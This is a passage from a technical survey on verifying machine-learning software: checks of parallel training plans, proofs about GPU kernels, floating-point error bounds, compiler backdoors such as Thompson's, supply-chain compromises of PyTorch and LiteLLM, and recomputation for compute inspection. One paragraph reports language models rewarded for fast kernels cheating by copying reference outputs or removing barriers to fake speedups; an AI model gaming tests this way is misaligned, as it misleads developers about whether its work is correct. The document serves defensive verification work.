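The two sets of times are not directly comparable. Scalify's graphs divided each model among 32 processor cores on Amazon's chips. They covered only inference, in which a trained model produces its output, so they contained no backward pass, gradients or weight updates. The evaluation is therefore little evidence of how well Scalify catches errors such as the gradient that was eight times too large. Zulkifli and colleagues attribute the restriction to inference to Amazon's software, not to their method. They also write that TrainVerify takes days for the largest Llama model, although Lu and colleagues report eight hours.

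Scalify found five previously unknown bugs in two of Amazon's frameworks and detected 17 of the 19 known bugs that the researchers reproduced. It also reports where in the source code the graphs first stop matching, which helps developers when the graphs contain many thousands of operations.

Scalify's answers depend on 25 general rules that the researchers wrote by hand. A wrong rule could make it accept a faulty graph, and a missing one could make it reject a correct graph. Even if a model passes, there could still be bugs in the communication software or in the compiler that turns the verified graph into machine code. Zulkifli and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that developers can rule out software bugs if a model passes but still performs badly.

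### The same model in two libraries

A company might test a model in Hugging Face's Transformers library and then serve it to users with vLLM, a library built for speed. If the two versions differ, the tests may not apply to the model that people use. TrainVerify and Scalify compare a model with a version of it split across chips, so the two graphs are mostly alike. But two libraries may implement the same model with different operations and store its weights differently.

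*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that compares such versions and works out many of its rewrite rules as it goes. Emerge runs both versions on the same input and looks for places where the numbers nearly match. It then proposes a general rule that would explain the match and tries to confirm the rule.

In GPT-2, for example, one library cuts a table into pieces 512 columns wide, while the other cuts it into three equal pieces. The results match if the table has 3 × 512 = 1,536 columns, but with 2,048 columns the first method would give four pieces. Emerge includes the width as a condition and proves the rule with an SMT solver.

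Other rules have weaker support. vLLM computes attention in a single GPU kernel whose inner workings do not appear in the graph, so Emerge can only test its rule for that step on random inputs. When Emerge reports that two versions are equivalent, the result may therefore depend partly on tests, which falls short of strict equivalence checking. Emerge still detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new problems that developers confirmed. Its evaluation, like Scalify's, used only inference graphs.

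### What these checks take on trust

A proof about a graph applies to the real run only if the graph describes that run correctly. TrainVerify gets both of its graphs from nnScaler. If nnScaler translated an operation in the model's code incorrectly, the same error could appear in both graphs and they would still match. Part of the calculation of the gradient's overall size is in ordinary code outside the graph, so Lu and colleagues added an equivalent version by hand. Megatron-LM divides models directly in its code and does not produce the kind of graph TrainVerify needs, so someone would have to extract one first.

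Both tools also assume that each operation matches its definition, so they do not check the GPU kernels that do the arithmetic or the library that carries data between chips. If that library returned 10 when it added 3 and 8, the plan would still pass. A run can also get stuck even when the plan is right. Wen and colleagues report that the first run of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on several machines never finished its first step. Every GPU was busy and no error appeared, but one exchange of data was still waiting on a single chip.

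The single-device model can also be wrong. When Wen and colleagues checked the training of GLM-5.3-Flash, they found that the software excluded the end-of-reply token from the loss, so the model was not trained to stop. A parallel plan that copied this mistake would pass TrainVerify, because the single-device model that serves as the specification contains it too.

Neither proof covers rounding errors. In another run that Wen and colleagues examined, the software stored weights in bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which 256 + 1 gives 256. The updates were so small that 92 per cent of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same, yet the loss looked normal. TrainVerify could not detect this problem because it treats weights as real numbers, which even the smallest update would change.

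## GPU kernels and proofs about the programs that do the arithmetic

TrainVerify and Scalify assume that each operation on each chip gives the right result, which is true only if the GPU kernels that carry out those operations are correct. Many kernels are only a few hundred lines long, but thousands of threads run the same code at once, and a mistake in how they share memory can corrupt the result of one run but not the next.

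### Threads, shared memory and barriers

Each thread uses its own number to decide which data to work on. To add two lists, for example, thread 5 adds the two numbers at position 5. Nvidia GPUs group threads into warps of 32, and several warps form a block. Each thread keeps its current values in private registers. The threads of a block also have a small, fast shared memory, and all threads can use the GPU's much larger global memory.

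A barrier makes threads wait until every thread in the group has reached it. In a matrix multiplication, the threads of a block copy a strip of each matrix into shared memory, wait at a barrier, multiply the strips, and wait again before copying in the next ones. The first wait prevents a thread from reading a number before another thread has copied it, and the second prevents a fast thread from overwriting a number that a slower one has not yet read.

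Both of these mistakes are data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that starts at 0:

| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | reads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | adds 1 and writes 1 | | 1 |
| 4 | | adds 1 and writes 1 | 1 |

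When two threads add to the same memory location at the same time, one of the additions can be lost. The xv6 operating system prevents this with locks. Machine-learning code more often gives each thread its own locations to write to and puts barriers between the stages.

### Why wrong GPU kernels pass their tests

Developers rewrite the same few dozen operations for each new GPU, number format and model size, because specialised versions run faster. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes the usual check, in which a developer runs the new version and a trusted one on random inputs and accepts the new one if the outputs differ by less than a set tolerance.

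Language models now write many of these versions, faster than experts can review them. A model rewarded for fast code that passes the tests may learn to cheat, for example by copying the reference output or removing barriers to gain speed (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025, *ProofWright*). *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of KernelBench, a common benchmark for this task, in which such tricks produced false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Leaving out the affected tasks reduced the overall speedup from 3.13 times to 1.49 times.

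Unintentional errors also pass tests. Vu and Tan found a function in the library attorch that keeps inputs that exactly equal a threshold, 0.5 by default, whereas PyTorch replaces them with 0. Random tests are unlikely to catch the difference because their inputs almost never equal 0.5 exactly. A GPU kernel in Triton-distributed adds its results to memory without first setting it to zero, which works when the memory happens to contain zeros. Another kernel, in the library fla, can write past the end of its output, into memory that the tests don't check.

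Some errors are smaller than the tolerance. FlagGems, another library, stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance of the inputs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover v, the program should compute 1/r² − ε, but it adds ε instead. With ε = 0.00001 and v = 1, it gets 1.00002, which looks like a rounding error. If the inputs are nearly identical and v is only 0.00001, it gets 0.00003, three times the right value.

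### Volta and the comparison of two GPU kernels

Volta, a tool that Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) present in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, compares the formulas that a reference version and an optimised version produce when symbols replace the input numbers, as in TrainVerify. For example, softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. For two scores a and b, a simple version gives the first probability as

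eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Faster versions subtract the larger score, M, to avoid overflow:

eᵃ⁻ᴹ / (eᵃ⁻ᴹ + eᵇ⁻ᴹ).

Multiplying the top and bottom by eᴹ gives the first formula, so the two agree for all real inputs.

Volta tries only one of the enormous number of orders in which the threads could run. It runs each thread in turn up to the next barrier and records which locations each has read and written. If two threads use the same location without a barrier between them and at least one of them writes to it, Volta reports a race. If there is no race, one order is enough, because swapping two neighbouring steps by different threads cannot change the result, and such swaps can turn any order into any other. Driscoll and colleagues checked the central lemma of this argument in Agda, a proof assistant.

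Volta's soundness theorem follows from it. If Volta finds no race or deadlock in either program and the formulas are equal, the programs give the same result for all real inputs and in every order of execution.

The method is also complete for a class of programs that the researchers call structured-CTAs (CTA is Nvidia's name for a block). In these programs, the number of threads, the tensor sizes, every memory address and every branch are known before the program runs. Completeness means that if the formulas differ, some real inputs make the outputs differ, so the method does not reject a correct program in this class just because it is written differently. Programs that pick the largest entries of a list are not in this class because their branches depend on the data.

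Completeness requires a reliable way to tell whether two formulas with exponentials are equal. Suppose p and q are polynomials and

p(x)eˣ + q(x)e²ˣ = 0 for every x.

Dividing by e²ˣ gives p(x)e⁻ˣ + q(x) = 0. As x grows, the first term shrinks to 0, so q(x) must also approach 0. Only the zero polynomial does this, so q is 0, and then p must be 0 too. Two such formulas are therefore equal only if their coefficients match, which a program can check. The proof does not cover exponentials inside exponentials, which arise when one softmax feeds another.

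Driscoll and colleagues tested Volta on seven versions of a program that adds up a list, taken from a well-known Nvidia tutorial. Volta proved the first four equivalent and found data races in the last three, which assume that the threads of a warp run in lockstep. Nvidia no longer guarantees this. The tests compared only the first thread block of each program, assuming that the other blocks behave the same way.

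### ProofWright and annotations for a verifier

ProofWright uses VerCors, an existing verifier, to check a single program for memory errors and races. VerCors uses the same kind of logic as the xv6 proof, except that threads can share ownership of a memory location. A thread needs full ownership to write to the location, but only some fraction of ownership to read it. VerCors needs annotations describing how the threads divide ownership, and ProofWright has a language model write them.

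ProofWright established memory safety and freedom from races for 74 per cent of the generated GPU kernels on KernelBench level 1, which consists of single operations. This added about three minutes per kernel on average. ProofWright showed that the code computes the right function for only 14 per cent of the kernels. These were all element-wise operations, in which each output depends on the input at the same position, so they did not include matrix multiplication.

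Chatterjee and colleagues describe a race in a generated program that had passed its tests. The program handles inputs in groups of four and deals with any leftovers separately. With seven inputs and one thread per block, the first block handles positions 4, 5 and 6, and the next handles 5 and 6 again. In the code shown in the paper, this overlap occurs only with blocks of one or two threads, and the overlapping threads write the same value, so the race probably doesn't cause wrong answers.

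The language model can write an annotation that is valid but too narrow. If it added a requirement that the number of inputs be a multiple of four, the program above would have no leftovers and could pass verification. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the model cannot cause a false result because a wrong annotation fails to verify. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, also object that ProofWright has a language model translate the code into Rocq for the proof about what the code does. A mistranslation could lead to a proof about a different program.

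### LARK's model of a GPU

LARK, published in November 2026, proves that a GPU kernel computes the same function as given PyTorch code. Agents write the proofs and Lean checks them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a matrix multiplication of about 300 lines in PTX, the instruction language that Nvidia's compilers produce before the final machine code. Each block, a single warp, repeatedly copies strips of the matrices into shared memory and multiplies them. A faulty version lacks the barrier before the next copy. It can still pass every test on a GPU where all the threads happen to finish reading in time, although PTX does not guarantee that they will.

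The proof needs a model of the machine, whose state contains every thread's position in the program, the registers and the different memories. Each instruction has a Lean definition that turns one state into the next. If a thread adds registers containing 2 and 5, the result register becomes 7, the thread moves to the next instruction, and everything else stays the same. If one of the registers has no value yet, the step is undefined, and LARK gives no theorem for a program that could reach such a step.

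A fixed program, not an agent, translates the GPU kernel into Lean. To check the translation, a second program prints the Lean data back as text, which must match the original file byte for byte. If the translator had dropped a barrier or confused two registers, the texts would differ, unless a bug in the printing program hid the mistake. Readers therefore have to trust the printing program instead of the translator's reader, which for PTX means 320 lines of code instead of 1,405.

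This check cannot detect a wrong definition of an instruction, so the researchers compared each definition's output with a real GPU's on random inputs. They found that they had defined one instruction as eˣ when the hardware computes 2ˣ.

### LARK's proofs of race freedom and equivalence

The model runs threads one after another up to the next barrier, while a real GPU runs them together. The two agree only if there are no races, so LARK has to prove race freedom first. Let W(i) be the locations that thread i writes between two barriers, and R(i) the locations it reads. For every pair of different threads i and j, the proof must show that

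W(i) and W(j) have no location in common, and

W(i) and R(j) have no location in common.

If thread i writes only to address 4i, the first condition holds, because 4i = 4j only when i = j. The second condition fails in the matrix program without its barrier, because one thread can write part of the next strip to a location that another thread is still reading. LARK reports the two threads and the location.

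Proving that the program computes the right matrix directly from hundreds of instructions would be unwieldy. An agent first rewrites them as loops and proves in Lean that the rewritten version behaves identically. Another proof then compares the loops with the PyTorch operation by induction. In the example, each strip supplies 16 of the 256 products in an output entry. After s strips, the running total for row r and column c should be

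A[r,1]·B[1,c] + … + A[r,16s]·B[16s,c].

The total starts at 0, which is correct for s = 0. If it is correct after s strips, the next strip adds the next 16 products, so it is correct after s + 1. After 16 strips, it is the sum of all 256 products.

### What LARK trusts and what it verified

LARK reports its assumptions with each result, including the machine model, the instruction definitions, the printing program and Lean itself. The argument that race-free threads can run one at a time comes from the research literature, not from a Lean proof. Agents wrote the Lean definitions of the PyTorch operations, and the researchers tested these definitions on random inputs. A mistake in a definition could make LARK certify the wrong function, though each definition is much shorter than the code and serves every GPU kernel for the same operation.

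The model also gives the GPU unlimited memory. A certified program could therefore produce the correct matrix while writing outside its allocated memory. ProofWright checks for this kind of error, so neither tool's result includes the other's.

Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on generated code for twelve single operations. With the language model GLM 5.3, LARK verified ten of the twelve in PTX, ten in AMD's language HIP and nine in CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++. The other runs reached their limit on attempts or spending, which does not mean that the code was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five larger programs that combine several operations, including attention, using an average of 107 million input tokens per program. LARK also rejected all 42 versions of correct programs to which the researchers had added an error.

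LARK then verified nine of the ten GPU kernels it was tried on, all from widely used libraries. The tenth, a softmax from llm.c, has a data race. In one case, thread 0 reads the last entry of a row while thread 80 may be writing it. The program discards the value thread 0 reads, so the race is harmless and no test of the output could find it. LARK verified the kernel after a one-line change removed the race.

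These were adapted versions, and nine of the ten adaptations changed what the code does. For instance, one multiplication routine from vLLM normally decodes 4-bit weights, but the adapted version uses 16-bit weights and omits the decoding. LARK also does not accept code that uses bfloat16, 8-bit numbers or the asynchronous instructions of recent Nvidia GPUs, which excludes much of the code that large models run on.

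### Racer's bugs in published libraries

Vu and Tan designed Racer to find bugs in code as developers publish it. Like Volta, it compares formulas, but it can handle all the blocks of a program, programs that run in several launches, and some asynchronous operations. It reports that two GPU kernels are equivalent, that they differ on a particular input, or that the result is inconclusive.

Vu and Tan ran Racer on 2,408 GPU kernels from 41 code repositories and found 82 bugs in 23 libraries. Of these, 76 were new, and developers had confirmed 41 by the time of the paper. One attention routine used the first attention head's data for every head, so all the heads gave the same output. Vu and Tan estimate that even an ideal tester with random inputs could have found only 47 of the 82. Nvidia's checking tool found 18 and Volta found nine. The comparison favours Racer because it leaves out any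 bugs that Racer missed, but it still shows that many published programs contain errors that ordinary tests would not have caught.

When Racer reports that two programs are equivalent, the result depends on the correctness of SymPy, a general algebra program, and of Racer's own code. Unlike LARK, which uses Lean, Racer has no small proof checker to confirm the result.

### SentryWard and specialised warps

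Recent Nvidia GPUs can copy data and multiply matrices in the background while threads do other work. Programmers use this by giving warps different jobs. A producer warp starts copying the next strips into shared memory while a consumer warp starts multiplying the current ones. A thread can move on before its operation has finished, so an ordinary barrier doesn't guarantee that the operation is complete.

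The tool *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) covers such programs. In the paper's example, the threads must wait for the last multiplication before they copy the result to global memory. If the programmer leaves out this wait, the output is correct only when the multiplication happens to finish first.

The newer barriers are easy to misuse. Each keeps two counts, one of arrivals still due and one of data still in transit, and opens when both are zero. Suppose one arrival is still due, and a thread arrives before registering the data it is about to copy. Both counts are then zero, so the barrier opens too early. If the thread arrives and registers the data in a single step, the barrier stays closed until the data has been copied.

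SentryWard first checks that each barrier opens at the same point in the program whatever the timing. It then builds a graph of which events must happen before others. There is a race if two operations use the same memory, at least one writes to it, and no path in the graph connects them. If there are no races, the result doesn't depend on timing, so SentryWard can compare the result's formula with a reference.

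The researchers checked 189 configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, each with fixed tensor sizes. SentryWard verified 105, typically in about 15 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible errors. Its findings led to fixes in CUTLASS, FlashMLA, FlashInfer and vLLM. It can also identify unnecessary waits. Removing them made some programs up to 15 per cent faster, so developers have a reason to use the tool even if they trust their tests.

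### Exact floating-point equality

Volta, LARK, Racer and SentryWard use real numbers in their comparisons. In October 2026, Browne and colleagues instead proved in Lean that generated CUDA code gives exactly the same 32-bit floating-point results as a specification. VerCors separately checked the code for races and memory errors. The Lean proof covers a version of the code that runs one thread at a time, so it applies to the GPU only when combined with the VerCors result.

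Comparing exact bits reveals differences that disappear when floating-point values are treated as real numbers. ReLU should turn both +0 and −0 into +0, but one generated program replaced only numbers below zero. Because −0 is not below zero, the program left it unchanged, and the check rejected the program. The two zeros compare as equal, but dividing 1 by them gives +∞ and −∞ respectively. Another program used a maximum function that ignores NaN, the value for undefined results, although the specification requires NaN to be passed on.

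Exponentials are harder because their exact rounding can vary between systems. The proofs treat the exponential as an unknown function that is the same in the reference and the GPU kernel. The result applies to a real machine only if the two use exponential functions that agree on every input.

Claude Opus 5 produced code with a Lean proof for all 30 problems, but VerCors accepted only 23, and 22 passed both checks:

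| Kind of operation | Problems | Lean proof | VerCors check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input per output | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Multiplication followed by other steps | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

This method gives no error bounds. The specification fixes the order of addition, so, as in CompCert, sums cannot be reordered. PyTorch's result on a GPU may differ from the specification in the last digits.

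### Bounds on the error of a reordered sum

An error bound would allow a different order while limiting the damage. *TAO* (2025), which concerns checking the results of neural networks, derives the standard one. Each addition in 32-bit arithmetic has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴. For a sum of n numbers, the errors build up to at most

γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

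For 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000, the absolute values add up to 200,000,001 and γ is about 0.00000012, so the bound, their product, is about 24. The two orders of addition give errors of 1 and 0, both well within the bound.

The bound holds for any order because no number goes through more than n − 1 additions. For the 4,096 products in one entry of `x @ W`, γ is about 0.024 per cent. If the absolute values of the products add up to 100, the results of two orders can differ by at most about 0.05, not counting error from rounding the products themselves. That difference could exceed the answer if positive and negative products nearly cancel. Adding in pairs gives a much tighter bound because each product goes through only 12 additions.

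*TAO* also gives a smaller bound that holds with high probability, assuming that the errors are independent and average zero. Errors on GPUs do not always meet these assumptions. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), which calculates test tolerances for low-precision GPU kernels, deals with hardware that cuts off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, which biases the errors in one direction. The size of this bias had to be measured on each GPU, so the resulting bound is only as reliable as the measurements. In a stress test on Nvidia's A100, errors exceeded a simpler bound but stayed within the measured one in all 240 configurations.

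*RESOLVE* (2026) uses a relation ≈ between machine numbers and real numbers, with the rule that if x ≈ r and y ≈ s, then the machine's x + y ≈ r + s. This rule permits any reordering but sets no limit on the error, so in the example above, the machine's 0 counts as an approximation of the true answer, 1. The paper leaves concrete error limits to future work, and none of the GPU verifiers described here proves one.

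### Below PTX

Before a GPU runs a PTX program, Nvidia's assembler translates it into the chip's own machine code and may reorder instructions. If a bug in the assembler moved a read to the wrong side of a barrier, the race that LARK had ruled out would return, even though the theorem about the PTX would still be true. The xv6 proof avoids this problem by covering the bytes that the processor runs. Such a proof for an Nvidia GPU would need a precise description of the machine code, but Vu and Tan note that PTX is the lowest level that Nvidia publicly documents. ProofWright starts from CUDA code, as do Browne and colleagues, so their results also depend on Nvidia's CUDA compiler.

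The driver then has to load the right machine code and pass it the right addresses. LARK's theorem assumes that the input and output tensors do not overlap in memory. If the driver gave two of them the same memory, the GPU kernel could overwrite its input. The chip also has to carry out each instruction as defined. LARK's comparisons with real GPUs test the assembler, driver and chip together, so they could reveal an instruction that always gives the wrong result. They would probably miss an error that needs a rare combination of instructions, or a defect in one particular chip.

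## Altered compilers, compromised packages and signed builds

LARK's theorem about a GPU kernel applies to one PTX file, and TrainVerify's applies to one training plan. They help an operator only if the machine runs that file or plan. An attacker can substitute something else in many ways, and an altered compiler is especially hard to notice because it can leave no trace in any source code.

### A backdoor that survives recompilation

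Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), explained how to hide a backdoor in a compiler whose source code is clean. Thompson, who had helped create the Unix operating system, had built such a compiler himself.

The trick works because many compilers compile themselves, so a compiler's binary can contain information that its source does not. Thompson's example is the symbol `\v`, which C programs use for a character with the code 11. To add this symbol, programmers first have to write the number 11 in the compiler's source. Once they have compiled and installed the new version, they can replace the 11 with `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates `\v` to 11. Every later version then gets the number from the binary that compiled it, even though the source no longer contains it.

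Thompson's backdoor made two additions to the compiler:

1. When it compiles the login program, it adds code that accepts a password the attacker knows.

2. When it compiles the compiler, it inserts both additions again.

The second addition has to reproduce its own text, which is a well-known programming exercise. The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the binary and restores the clean source. Anyone who later rebuilds the compiler from the clean source uses the altered binary to do it, and that binary inserts the backdoor again.

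Thompson's original backdoor code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix system. The compiler's clean source produced a 10,724-byte file when built with the unaltered compiler and a 12,918-byte file when built with the altered one. Cox then used the altered compiler to rebuild the login program from clean source, and logged in as the administrator with the secret password.

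Thompson once arranged for another group at Bell Labs to install the altered compiler. A bug made it grow each time it compiled itself, and the group noticed. They eventually broke the part that copied the backdoor, though Thompson was not sure they ever understood what it was.

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. His conclusion applies to proofs as well as to human review. An operator cannot infer from a proof about C source code how a binary built by an altered compiler like Thompson's will behave.

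### Compiling the compiler twice

The best-known defence is diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in 1998, and Wheeler (2010), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed it into a method with a formal proof. Suppose A is the suspect compiler's binary, s is its published source, and T is a different compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, where A supposedly compiled itself, the steps are:

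1. Compile s with A. The result should be A again.

2. Compile s with T, and call the result X.

3. Compile s with X, and call the result Y.

4. Check whether Y and A are identical, bit for bit.

X and A normally contain different machine instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if both do what s describes, they behave the same way. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into different files, but both files print 4. Here the program is a compiler, and its output is another compiled file, so A and X should produce the same file when they compile s. A produces a copy of itself and X produces Y, so Y should equal A.

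If A contains Thompson's backdoor, step 1 still succeeds, because A inserts the backdoor when it compiles its own source. T does not insert it, so X and Y are clean and Y differs from A. With the compilers in Cox's demonstration, A would be 12,918 bytes and Y only 10,724. If an older compiler built A, the method is the same, except that step 2 compiles the older compiler's source.

The proof requires that nothing in T, the computers or the comparison program alters this result. T may contain backdoors that don't affect it. To pass the check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the defender can choose T after the attack. T must also implement the language in the way s relies on, including any non-standard features s uses.

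The compiler described by s must also always give the same output for the same input. If it writes the date into each file, for example, Y and A will differ even when neither has been tampered with. A mismatch therefore shows that A does not match its source or that one of the assumptions is false, and someone has to investigate to find out which.

A match shows that s accurately describes A, so reviewers can read the source instead of the machine code. They still have to read the source, because a backdoor in it would pass the check.

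Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes how other developers later used it on GNU Mes, a small compiler intended as a starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system from source. They got identical files on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC. Wheeler considers this limited evidence because the three systems shared many components.

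In diverse double-compiling, the trusted compiler can be slow because it only has to compile one program. CompCert would therefore suit the role well, but it compiles C and GCC is now written in C++, so the chain would have to start from an older version of GCC. The method is less useful for Nvidia's GPU assembler because Nvidia does not publish the source code that outsiders would need to compile.

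### How the wrong package reached PyTorch users

Attackers rarely need anything as elaborate as Thompson's compiler. In December 2022, one of them reached PyTorch users by registering a package name.

PyTorch publishes a test version every night. The Linux version used to depend on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index. Nobody had registered that name on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software, and an attacker uploaded a malicious package there under the same name. The standard installer, pip, gave PyPI priority when it found the name in both places, so it installed the attacker's package.

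PyTorch warned everyone who had installed the nightly Linux version through pip between 25 and 30 December to remove it. The malicious package collected the username, machine name, system settings, access keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them to an outside server. It ran only when a program imported the Triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The attack did not affect the stable releases. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack with the new name.

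The attacker did not change PyTorch's source code or the genuine torchtriton. A proof about either would have remained true, but the installer would still have fetched the wrong file.

### Stolen credentials and LiteLLM

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface, under the package's own name rather than an unclaimed one. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces them to an access token that leaked through a compromised dependency, Trivy, which developers use to scan software for security problems. The malicious code searched for credentials and sent them to the attackers.

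Malicious versions of LiteLLM stole data that included cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that programs use to access AI services. The package had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a wider campaign that had begun with Trivy five days earlier. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, but three days later malicious versions of another package, telnyx, appeared.

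The published LiteLLM packages did not match the project's source code, so anyone who reviewed only the source would have missed the malware. Five weeks later, the maintainers of PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising PyTorch training, reported malicious code in their releases, according to OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026).

### What each defence establishes

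Several defences address parts of this problem:

| Defence | What a valid result shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with the signing key approved exactly these bytes | A thief may have the key, or the owner may have signed bad code |
| Provenance record | A particular build service reports that it used this source, these settings and these dependencies | The service may be compromised, or the source may be malicious |
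| Reproducible build | This source and these tools produce exactly these bytes | The source or the tools may contain a backdoor |
| Attestation | A chip with a recognised key recorded this software as the machine loaded it | The software may have bugs or change later in memory, or the chip may be compromised |
| Proof about the binary | These bytes meet the formal specification | The specification may be wrong or incomplete, or the machine may run different bytes |

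To sign a file, a developer computes its hash, a short number that in practice changes whenever the file does. The developer then signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Signing would have stopped the fake torchtriton package only if pip had required a signature from PyTorch's key, because the attacker could easily have signed the package with a different key.

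Software signed with the right key can still be unsafe. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code into updates that the company then signed and distributed. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) reports that about 18,000 organisations downloaded them. It also describes Sigstore, a signing system that replaces long-lived keys with temporary ones linked to a person's login and records each signature in a public log. Someone who steals the login can still sign a package, but the owner may notice the unexpected entry in the log.

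Provenance records contain more detail than signatures. A record that follows SLSA, a common standard, identifies the build service and lists its instructions and the hashes of the dependencies it used. An attacker with only an upload token, as in the LiteLLM case, could not obtain a genuine record from the project's build service, so an installer that required one would reject the package. But an attacker inside the build service could obtain a valid record for a malicious file.

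With reproducible builds, SolarWinds customers or an independent organisation could have rebuilt the updates and found bytes that did not come from the source code. But rebuilding the compromised release of XZ Utils, a compression tool in most Linux distributions, would only have reproduced its backdoor, because the malicious code was in the project's own test files and build scripts. Enyedi recounts how a contributor hid it there after gaining the project's trust.

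Somebody also has to carry out these checks. Cox observes that almost nobody compares the programs in open-source operating systems with their source code, even though they could.

For attestation, the security chip typically combines the hash of each component with the value it already holds:

m₁ = H(m₀, boot loader), m₂ = H(m₁, operating system kernel), and so on.

If an attacker replaces the boot loader, m₁ changes, and so does every later value. The chip signs the final value together with a fresh random number from the operator, so an attacker cannot reuse an old report. The operator needs a list of acceptable values to compare with the signed value. If that list comes from a machine that already has the malicious package, the comparison will succeed despite the compromise.

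A proof about the binary, such as the one for xv6, rules out any backdoor that breaks the specification, whichever compiler inserted it. Thompson's attack could still succeed through the proof checker, which is itself a compiled program, if an altered compiler built a checker that accepts a false proof. Checking the proof in both Rocq and Lean, built with unrelated compilers, would make the attack much harder.

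### Rebuilding PyTorch bit for bit

Some large programs can already be rebuilt exactly. The developers of the programming language Go publish tools for reproducing its compiler and related programs, and used them to check Ubuntu's copy without running Ubuntu. Each version of the Go compiler is built with an earlier release, going back to Go 1.4, whose compiler was written in C. Cox argues that a hidden backdoor could not survive this process, because the compiler never has to compile itself. But the chain still begins with a C compiler, which somebody has to check separately.

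No comparable public demonstration seems to exist for PyTorch's official GPU packages. Outsiders cannot currently rebuild them completely from source, because they depend on Nvidia libraries whose source is not public. An outsider could compare those libraries with Nvidia's own copies, but this would only show that PyTorch's developers had not changed them.

The open part of PyTorch could in principle be reproducible. Its developers would have to fix the version of every compiler and dependency and keep dates, directory names and user names out of the compiled files. In Cox's demonstration, two copies of the same compiler differed by six bytes because each contained the name of its source file. It would be easier to start with a version without GPU support.

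Even an exact rebuild of the package would not cover all the code that runs. PyTorch can generate GPU kernels on the user's machine to suit a particular model. These kernels are not in the downloaded package, so nobody can compare them with a published hash unless the compiler produces the same code on every machine with the same settings. An attestation made at startup would not cover them either.

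### Recomputing a run

A company could install the right version of PyTorch but use different software for a particular run. One way to check is to repeat part of the run with the declared software and compare the results.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a system of this kind for agreements between countries that do not trust each other. In the proposal, devices on the network cables record what enters and leaves the AI servers. The data centre's owner keeps each record, and the inspecting country receives only a signed hash of it. The inspectors later choose some records at random. The owner must submit them to an isolated facility, where computers run the declared model again and compare its output with the record.

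The owner cannot change a record afterwards, because its hash would no longer match, and does not know in advance which records the inspectors will choose. If one run in 10,000 breaks the agreement, a random check of 30,000 runs has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation. Being caught even once would defeat a country's attempt to cheat in secret.

A government might compel or infiltrate the company that makes the chip, so Cankaya does not rely on attestation alone. Several devices from different suppliers would compute the hashes, and each side would use hardware it trusts to check the other's. As with diverse double-compiling, an attacker would have to corrupt several independent systems in the same way.

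### Why small differences prevent an exact match

A compiler can usually produce identical output every time, but AI software often does not. GPU threads may add numbers in a different order from run to run, and batch size can also change the result, as it did in the ProCerDCL tests.

A single operation whose result varies can change the model's output, because every later layer uses that result. Suppose the two most likely next tokens have scores of 5.0001 and 5.0000. A tiny change in rounding can reverse their order, so the model picks a different token. Later tokens depend on that choice, so the rest of the reply may be completely different. If the inspectors compare hashes, a single changed bit makes the comparison fail.

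A company can record the random seed (the starting value from which software generates its random choices) and reuse it. Making the arithmetic repeatable is harder, because the second run would need to add numbers in the same order, which usually requires the same type of chip, GPU kernels, software versions and batches. Some of the fastest GPU kernels do not guarantee a fixed order, so the company might have to use slower ones. The need for the same type of chip also makes it harder to repeat the run on truly independent hardware.

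The inspectors could instead allow small differences. The rounding bounds in *TAO* are one way to set the limit, but any limit lets a cheater make changes small enough to stay within it. A check that compared only the final predictions could accept a model with slightly altered weights, as ordinary tests did in the ProCerDCL experiments.

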